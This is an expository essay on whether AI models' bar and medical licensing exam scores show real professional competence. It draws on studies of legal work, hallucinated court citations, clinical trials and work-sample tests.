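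The written half used questions from July 2022. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one part of a question at a time and reworded some parts slightly to make complete sentences. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on marks by comparing its answers with good answers from real candidates. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, where 4 is usually a pass. It made some serious mistakes, such as misapplying the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law. OpenAI checked the questions against the model's training data and found no sign that it had seen them.

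GPT-4's total was 157 + 84 + 56 = 297 points. A score of 270 is enough to pass in the vast majority of states that use the exam. To reach it, GPT-4 needed 113 of the 200 points for writing, and it got 140. It would have fallen short only if the two graders had scored its writing more than 27 points too high. The pass is therefore fairly secure, and Martínez accepts it.

### Whether GPT-4 was in the top 10%

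OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's bar exam score as 298 and placed it at about the 90th percentile. Newspapers and law professors repeated the percentile, but OpenAI didn't document where it came from, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles.

Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, found that the figure fits an old Illinois chart for the February exam. Most people take the bar exam in July, and the February candidates are mainly those who failed in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's position against other groups.

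| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July figures for the whole exam come from the Illinois charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez had to estimate the spread of scores from the published average and New York's pass rate, on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. The last row follows from the one above it. If 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4, then GPT-4 beats 62 − 31 = 31 of the 69 who pass out of every hundred, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the result for a score of 300.)

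The 15th percentile for writing is the most striking number in the table and the least certain. Martínez calculated it by leaving out everyone who scored below 135 on the written half. But a candidate can pass with a lower written score if their multiple-choice score is high enough, so GPT-4 probably ranked a little above the 15th percentile among people who passed.

The marks for GPT-4's writing could have been too high. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed marking guide and first practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues did none of this, and they knew that the answers were GPT-4's. They did send samples to other lawyers, who gave marks at least as high. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th if it deserved nine points fewer for writing. GPT-4's results on other writing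 exams are a reason to suspect generous marking. For example, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an American school exam in English literature.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the comparison group. In the preprint of Martínez's paper, GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt only asked it to answer, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. These scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates. Martínez also repeated the original procedure 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly what Katz and colleagues had reported. Their multiple-choice score is therefore reliable for the prompts they used.

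On this evidence, OpenAI's percentile was wrong for any group of test-takers readers would have had in mind. GPT-4 scored about average among people who passed, doing better than most of them on the multiple-choice questions but worse on the essays.

### What the right percentile would have shown

Even if OpenAI had been right and GPT-4 had outscored 90% of the people who become lawyers, it would be unclear what this meant for legal work, partly because candidates have little to gain from a high score. In Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. A recruit who can run one has no reason to train for a faster time, so beating most recruits by a few seconds is a modest achievement.

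A bigger difficulty is that a percentile only ranks candidates on the material in the exam. Inferring job performance from it requires knowing how closely bar scores correlate with the quality of legal work. Until recently, researchers had hardly studied this relationship, called criterion validity, even for people.

The most direct evidence comes from a study in Nevada. Researchers contacted all 1,414 lawyers who had joined the state's bar after taking its exam between 2014 and early 2020, and 524 took part. Each lawyer named supervisors, colleagues and judges who knew their work, and the researchers asked these people to rate the lawyer on 26 skills that earlier studies had linked to effective lawyering. They then compared the ratings with the lawyers' scores on their first attempt at the exam.

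The relationship was weak. After controlling for age, gender, race and experience, the researchers found that lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the bar exam were rated about 4% higher by judges, 2% higher by supervisors and no higher by colleagues. On a five-point scale, 4% is 0.2 points. The performance test, the part of the exam most like real work, predicted ratings no better than the rest. The researchers concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict who will be an effective lawyer.

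That conclusion is a little too strong. Bar scores explained up to 12% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of about 0.35. That figure is for the best case and doesn't account for other differences between the lawyers, but many employers would be glad to have a hiring test that good. The ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, which makes any effect look small when expressed as a percentage of five points. The exam's main purpose is to keep people out, but everybody in the study had eventually passed, so it can't show how clients would have fared with the people who were excluded.

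Other studies have had mixed results. Kinsler (2017) found that, among 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee, those who had needed two attempts at the exam were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed the first time. But discipline is a crude measure, since only about 0.25% of American lawyers faced it in 2019. Foster (2021) gave a practice version of the multiple-choice section to 16 lawyers listed as outstanding in a professional ranking. None would have passed, and those with the longest careers did worst. They had nothing at stake and probably hadn't revised, but they were evidently doing well in their work without most of the knowledge the exam requires.

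So even among people, the bar exam score adds only a little to what a law degree and a licence already suggest about their ability to do legal work. A language model has no law degree, so any conclusion about its ability would have to rest on the score alone.

### What the exam leaves out

A test has content validity if it covers what the job requires, and its makers can show this without studying outcomes. They normally begin with a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do. Howarth (2020), in *The Professional Responsibility Case for Valid and Nondiscriminatory Bar Exams*, explains that since the 1970s American employers have had to justify their hiring tests in this way if the tests exclude one racial group much more than another. Bar examiners have not had to, because the courts decided that they are not employers. In one of those cases, in 1975, the judges upheld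 Georgia's bar exam even though they noted that it disadvantaged black candidates and had never undergone a professional validation study.

Researchers outside the licensing authorities have since done much of this work. The 26 skills in the Nevada study came from interviews at a law school in California and surveys of its graduates. A later project used 50 focus groups, with more than 200 participants, to identify 12 "building blocks" of minimum competence. According to *Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* (2017), the exam makes candidates memorise hundreds of rules they will never use, yet licenses people who can't interview a client, write an engagement letter or negotiate.

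How much these omissions matter depends on the kind of lawyer. Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), many described legal research and writing as a relatively small part of their jobs. They usually adapt a motion that a colleague has already written. Much of their work is talking to clients to explain what will happen in court, weigh a plea deal against the risks of a trial, and win enough trust to learn what really happened. A junior lawyer at a large commercial firm may spend most of the week on research and drafting, so the exam leaves out less of that job.

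After ChatGPT came close to passing the multiple-choice section, the law professors Merritt and Bilek argued in a newspaper article that clients would keep hiring human lawyers because people are far better at drawing out facts and goals. They may have been right about the models of the time, but they didn't test the claim. Passing an exam that omits interviewing is no evidence either way about whether a model can interview.

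Some states are changing the bar exam for people. Nevada's Supreme Court approved a replacement in May 2025 that includes a period of supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*). Oregon has a programme in which examiners judge documents that candidates wrote for real clients. Both test skills that examiners used to assume candidates had.

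### Invented cases

Lawyers have to support their arguments by citing real cases. Early language models were weak at this, but the bar exam hardly tests it. Its performance tests supply all the sources, and its multiple-choice questions require only a letter. Some of the prompts that Katz and colleagues used asked GPT-4 to cite authority for its multiple-choice answers, but the automated marking counted only whether it had chosen the right option.

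Three months after GPT-4 passed the bar exam, a judge in New York fined two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, later began collecting court decisions about such filings. His database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

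The total can only go up, so the number of new cases is more informative, and it has been falling. Charlotin counted 462 filings with invented material in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 in the fourth quarter with more than five weeks left. Courts take time to notice a false citation and rule on it, so the latest figures will probably rise. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered.

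His explanation is plausible, because people seem to be using AI more for legal work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while false citations are falling, the error rate per use must be falling too. But most of the cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, whom the survey doesn't cover. Lawyers may also have become more careful about checking. Hicks also warns of arguments that cite only real cases but subtly damage the client's position, which a judge has no particular reason to report.

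Court cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. To measure one, researchers have to put questions to a system and check every answer. Magesh and colleagues (2025) did this with commercial legal research tools that search a database of legal sources and pass the results to a language model. Some of the companies had advertised this method as a cure for invented citations. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the tools still gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Models that could have passed the bar exam were therefore getting many research questions wrong. The models behind such tools have since improved, so these rates are a poor guide to what a lawyer would get today.

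### Trials with and without AI

Other researchers have run randomised trials to measure how using AI affects legal work. Chance decides who gets the tool, so differences in the results are probably due to the tool rather than to who chose to use it.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first such trial of legal analysis. They gave realistic assignments to 59 law students, some with GPT-4 and some without, and marked the work without knowing which had been done with GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly better, and not on every task. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, supposedly beating 90% of candidates. If it could really do legal tasks better than most new lawyers, one would expect students who could copy its answers to have produced much better work.

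A second trial, by Schwarcz and colleagues, tested two newer systems. OpenAI's o1-preview model reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, a commercial tool, looks up legal sources. The researchers worked with practising lawyers to write six tasks, such as an email to a client, a contract and an analysis of a complaint. They randomly assigned each of 127 students two tasks to do with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI, so that they could compare each student's work with and without help (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

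This time both systems clearly improved the quality of the work, according to Marginal Revolution's summary, *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that o1-preview mostly improved the depth and clarity of the analysis, while Vincent mostly saved time, especially for weaker students. The students and tasks differed from those in the first trial, so the better result may not be entirely due to better models.

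The gains also depend on how a tool presents its results. In a 2024 experiment, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. When AI wrote summaries, the students were no faster and their work was no better. In both cases the AI had to find the important parts of the complaint, so a test of the model alone could easily have failed to show the difference.

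*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a task closer to a real legal decision. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can rule for the creditor by default, and somebody has to check that the creditor's papers are in order. In a randomised trial, people who used an AI tool designed for this check were faster and more accurate. The paper suggests that this may be the first trial on a legal task to find both. Schwarcz and colleagues had already reported gains in speed and quality, but graders' opinions of a memo are more open to dispute than whether a reviewer caught a missing document.

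All of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. They are good evidence for a firm deciding whether to buy a tool, but only indirect evidence of what the AI could do alone, because a person can correct a model's mistakes or fail to use its good ideas.

### AI compared directly with lawyers

A few tests have given AI systems and lawyers the same tasks. In February 2025 the company Vals AI compared several commercial legal tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks. At least one tool scored higher than the lawyers on four tasks, including summarising documents and answering questions about them. The best tool tied with the lawyers at arranging events from a set of documents in chronological order. The lawyers were better at revising contracts and at research in American companies' public filings.

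*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) had 50 law students rate work by a junior lawyer and by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The students often rated the models' work at least as highly as the lawyer's for drafting and for spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. The models did worse at specialised research, where they often invented material. The students were a convenience sample, and raters who are still in training may prefer fluent, thorough answers to correct ones. The results also depend partly on how good the lawyer was, since all the human work came from one person.

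By 2025, these comparisons showed AI systems doing as well as lawyers or better at several tasks that firms pay for, which contradicts the idea that AI can pass legal exams but can't do legal work. The models in both studies are now well out of date. In all of these tasks, though, the evaluators had already collected the documents and decided what to ask. In practice, a lawyer often has to find out what the client wants, discover which documents exist and work out which question matters. Neither these studies nor the trials with students tested AI systems on that work. Tests that span many occupations sometimes include legal work, but they too mostly start from a finished set of instructions.

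A firm could use these results without settling whether AI is a competent lawyer. If it needs contracts summarised, the Vals AI comparison is far more relevant than a bar score, and a trial on its own contracts would be better still. For a person with a legal problem and no lawyer, the skills that the exam leaves out matter most, because no one else will prepare the file or check the AI's answer.

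### Exam scores as a record of progress

The exam might still be a useful measure of progress. On the multiple-choice section, where guessing gives 25%, Katz and colleagues found that scores rose from 34.2% for a version of GPT-3 to 45.1% for GPT-3.5, 49.2% for an early ChatGPT and 75.7% for GPT-4. These gains probably reflect more than a better ability to take exams. For instance, GPT-4's essay on the law of evidence covered all four requirements for expert testimony, while ChatGPT's missed one and discussed a rule that the question hadn't asked about.

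The scores were also useful for prediction. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), two members of the same team reported that GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% with the best prompt. They expected a model to pass the multiple-choice section within 18 months, and one did so in about three. Martínez doesn't dispute the progress. He estimates that GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd, which he calls impressive.

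This defence is right about legal knowledge. Giving two models the same exam, with the same prompts and marking, is a reasonable way to compare how much law they know. It's also reasonable to expect a model that knows more law to be more useful to lawyers, since models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The risk that developers have trained a model on the exam questions, or on very similar ones, grows the longer the questions are public, but this probably explains little of GPT-4's improvement.

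The defence does not make a pass evidence of competence, because the share of passing models that are competent can change while the scores stay the same. In the invented example, 20% of models with the tested knowledge also had the practical skills. Suppose developers spend two years teaching their models to ask clients questions and check their sources, and the share rises to 70%. A model that passes now has a 70% chance of being competent instead of 20%, but the exam results are the same because the models were already passing.

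Something like this may have happened between the two trials with law students. GPT-4 had passed the bar exam but barely improved the quality of students' work, while o1-preview improved it noticeably. The researchers found this difference by giving students legal assignments and reading their work, and a passing bar exam score for o1-preview would not have revealed it.

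## Medical licensing exams and the care of patients

Language models have passed the exams required to practise medicine, as they have in law. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes its questions from licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%, and the best models score close to 100%. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* reports that three models scored 93% to 96% on 200 German exam questions that medical students got right 35% of the time. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 94.3% on 1,426 multiple-choice cases from Medscape, a website for health professionals. The answer that most of the site's respondents chose was right 85.0% of the time.

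Passing a medical licensing exam is weaker evidence of competence for an AI model than for someone who has been through medical school, for the same reasons as with the bar exam. But there is much better evidence about how meaningful the scores are in medicine. Researchers have altered exam questions to see which features of them the models depend on, and have run trials with thousands of patients.

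### What an exam question supplies

Most medical exam questions are vignettes, short written cases followed by a list of possible answers. One might describe a 58-year-old smoker who has had chest pain for two hours, give his blood pressure and heart tracing, and ask which of five treatments he needs. Somebody has already interviewed the man, examined him and ordered the right test. The examiners guarantee that the case has a best answer and that it is among the options. The test-taker does not have to persuade the man to accept the treatment or check on him a week later.

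In a consultation, the same man might say that he has indigestion and wants something for it. The doctor has to suspect that it could be something else, think of the possible causes herself, ask the right questions and choose the tests. The results may not settle which cause is correct. She then has to persuade a man who came for an antacid to go to hospital.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between these two starting points the preformulation gap. A chatbot can miss a warning sign or falsely reassure a patient before anyone has turned the complaint into a well-formed problem, and a vignette-based test does not cover that stage.

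### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

| Model | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
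|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text and table differ on which fall belongs to which of the three models in the third row. The two models with the smallest falls, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are the only ones of the six that their developers had trained to reason at length.

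The altered questions are harder than the originals, although Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both because the medicine is the same. To answer an original question, a model only has to find the best option, but to answer an altered one it has to reject every option that names a diagnosis or treatment. If a model correctly rejects a wrong option 95% of the time, and its judgements are independent, it will reject all four wrong options on a five-option question only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), which is about what the two reasoning models scored. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study didn't test any.

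The result still matters for patients, regardless of what it implies about reasoning. Someone may ask a chatbot whether a headache is from stress or a migraine when the cause is something else, and a model that picks the more likely of the two will then mislead them.

### Removing the options

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model does better or worse when it doesn't have to choose from a list. They were following up a widely reported study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 16 variants of each of four vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues had instructed the model to answer with a letter from A to D and not to ask questions.

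For one asthma emergency, some models did much better when they could answer in their own words than when the question was multiple choice. GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0 correct answers to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This apparently strong evidence that multiple-choice tests hide what models can do didn't hold up across more cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on all 60 of the original study's basic vignettes. The models scored 81.8% with the exam-style prompt and 78.7% when they answered a patient-style message freely. They did best, at 84.4%, when they answered the patient-style message with an answer letter.

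Some of the difference came from the grading. Two AI graders converted each free answer into a letter, and they disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to patient-style messages. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers marked as not urgent enough rose from 17% with the exam-style prompt to 50% with free answers. But 60% of those free answers asked the patient to check or report something and made the advice depend on the result. In a real conversation the patient could have replied, and the model might then have sent them to hospital.

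### Making the model ask

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and other systems from 2025, on 29 standard cases. They presented each case in stages, so the models had to start reasoning before they had all the facts. Medical students marked the answers at each stage against a standard reference manual (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*). Once the models had all the relevant information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did consistently poorly at earlier steps such as listing the possible diagnoses (Technology Networks). In practice, doctors use that list to decide which tests to order. In this study, the researchers gave the models the next facts whatever they had proposed, so the final score doesn't show what happens when a model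 fails to ask for them.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who had real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini. One was the plain Gemini 2.0 Flash model, which left users to decide what to mention. The other four kept asking for more information, two with the standard questions that medical students learn and two with questions of their own.

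The researchers checked the chatbots against diagnoses that users later reported receiving from a clinician. They counted a chatbot as right if the diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The two chatbots that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, the four had "27.57% higher accuracy" than plain Gemini. If that means percentage points, plain Gemini was right about 47% of the time. If it means a relative increase, plain Gemini was right about 59% of the time. Either way, instructions to interview the user made the same kind of model much more accurate.

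The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. However, the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis to check against.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), members of the public valued a chatbot that asked questions first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

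### People with a chatbot

A model that can produce the right answer must also convey it to the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost in that step. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

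The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
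|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's odds of success on conditions were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If 34.5% of the people with a model succeeded, their odds were 0.345/0.655 = 0.53, so the control group's odds were 1.76 × 0.53 = 0.93, a success rate of 48%. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care, for which 43.0% of all participants' answers were right.

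The table allows two comparisons. Comparing people who had a model with the model alone shows how much performance is lost when people use it, which is at least 60 percentage points for naming conditions and 12 for choosing care. Comparing them with the control group shows whether the model helped. The people who used it were worse at naming conditions, and there was no clear difference in their choice of care. An exam score measures the model alone, like the first row of the table, so it can't show how much performance is lost or whether the model helps people.

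The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 60 points. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have named more.

### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show that accuracy fell at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the whole scenario, a drop of about 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

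Much of the first loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

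The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Public accounts of the study emphasise different causes of failure. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) emphasises the models' inaccurate and inconsistent information. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, says that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. The transcripts support both accounts, but neither problem would appear in a test where the model reads a complete case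 and answers alone.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests could have predicted the results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios and found almost no relationship between the models' scores on these questions and people's success with the models. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

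Simulated patients were no better a guide to how people would perform. When GPT-4o played the participant, 60.7% of the answers named a relevant condition, but simulated patients and people had difficulty with different scenarios. The simulated patients' results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

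### Clinicians with AI advice

Early experiments with trained clinicians were not encouraging, although one would expect clinicians to lose less because they know which facts matter and can recognise bad advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Later results have been more mixed. For example, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial from 2025, reports a benefit.

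The largest studies in working clinics come from Penda Health, a network in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit, so the clinician doesn't have to decide whether to consult the model or what to ask it. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to look at a red one before continuing.

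*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits in 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the AI tool and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. These improvements are substantial, but the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write better notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study.

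Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

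The trial therefore leaves open whether the tool helped patients. The researchers had planned for only enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, and most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly.

Agweyu and colleagues also found that clinicians did not act on much of the model's good advice, as Bean and colleagues had found in their transcripts with the public. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice were not clinically justified.

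### AI that sees the patient first

An AI system can also work with a doctor by interviewing the patient first. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, and 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked the patients about their symptoms by text and produced a list of possible diagnoses for each patient and their doctor.

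Eight weeks later, the researchers worked out the final diagnoses from the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know whether the work was AMIE's or a doctor's rated the quality of AMIE's diagnoses, and the safety and appropriateness of its treatment plans, about the same as the doctors'. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

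This is a much more realistic test than an exam, because AMIE had to gather the facts from real patients. But the doctors had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so the study doesn't compare AMIE with doctors working alone. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE would have looked right if the doctor had accepted its suggestion. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 cases where a test did confirm the diagnosis.

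The clinic had also ruled out emergencies, and a doctor watched every conversation. No doctor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, although one corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. Two patients had to leave the study because their real concerns, a pregnancy-related problem and a mental health problem, differed from the reasons on their bookings, a kind of mismatch that exam candidates never have to discover.

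In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of a similar idea with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Their chatbot, PreA, used a small model from the GPT-4 series to take a history and write a report for the specialist. Consultations fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Patients had already spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time for the specialists but not for them. The main outcomes didn't include diagnostic accuracy, and the specialists' notes on diagnosis and treatment didn't differ detectably between the groups.

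### Whether newer models do better

Most of the studies with patients or clinicians used models that are well out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and both Nairobi studies used GPT-4o. Researchers, including Fraile Navarro and colleagues, have tested newer models on written cases, but nobody seems to have used newer models to repeat the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

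The Fitbit study shows that a model can recover missing facts when instructed to interview the user, and newer models often ask for more information on their own. These questions would reduce the first of the two losses. More medical knowledge would do little to reduce the second, which happened after the model had already mentioned a correct condition. Committing to one clear recommendation might reduce that loss, but it would also make the model's mistakes more persuasive.

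Recent studies don't always measure the outcome that would settle this. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested three chatbots with 5,960 American adults. Those who used either of the two designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment were more likely to feel ready for it and confident about what to ask than those who used an ordinary chatbot. Clinicians also rated their conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. Feeling prepared has some value, but it doesn't establish that the advice was good, just as participants who told Bean and colleagues that the AI "seemed pretty confident" had not necessarily been advised well.

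Repeating the 2024 experiment would be cheap. The scenarios and the lists of correct answers are public, and Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. A developer could afford to repeat it for every new model and publish the result next to the model's exam score.

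## Tests made from samples of paid work

Exams test some of the knowledge a professional needs. A more direct way to find out whether an AI system can do a job is to give it pieces of the job, which psychologists call a work-sample test. An employer uses one when she has a translator translate a page before hiring him. The tasks come from real work, and the judges apply the standard that paid workers have to meet.

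Researchers have built several work-sample tests for AI since 2025, and the results seem inconsistent at first. GPT-6 Astra completed about 21% of the freelance projects in one test. In another, which used office tasks, it met about 65% of the requirements but finished none of the tasks well enough for the employer to accept the work.

### Defining AGI by the value of work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is. People already pay for work and decide whether it is good enough, so researchers can use the same prices and standards.

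Applying the definition, though, requires a list of jobs and a standard of success. "Most" is a proportion, so the jobs also need weights. "Outperform" could mean beating an average worker or the best one, judged on quality alone or on quality relative to price.

The list also reflects the jobs of a particular year. Most American workers in 1800 worked on farms, so tractors and combine harvesters would come close to satisfying a definition based on that year's jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reply in *Remote Labor Index* that AI differs from earlier machines. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to do new jobs too, provided that its developers had not tailored it to the tasks on the list. The argument is reasonable, but a high score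 alone can't show that the AI wasn't tailored in this way.

### Dividing jobs into tasks

A common starting point for a list is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It covers about 900 occupations, lists roughly 20 tasks for a typical one, and includes ratings of how important each task is and how often workers do it. Researchers can combine the tasks with wages to estimate the share of paid work that an AI system could do:

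share = Σ Wⱼfⱼ / Σ Wⱼ

Here Wⱼ is the total pay of everyone in occupation j, and fⱼ is the fraction of their working time spent on tasks the AI can do. If f is 0.8 in every occupation, the share is 80%, but the AI can't do any job completely. If f is 1 in occupations that earn 80% of all wages and 0 in the rest, the share is again 80%, but the AI can do those jobs completely. Both cases would count as "most economically valuable work", but the consequences for workers would be very different.

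Dividing a job into tasks also loses the connections between them. O*NET lists interviewing clients as one of a lawyer's many tasks, but what the client says determines what the research should look for and what the contract should contain. Coordination is lost too. An architect's drawing can be good in itself and still be useless if it doesn't fit the engineer's plans. Someone also has to take responsibility for the result, which involves more than completing the last task.

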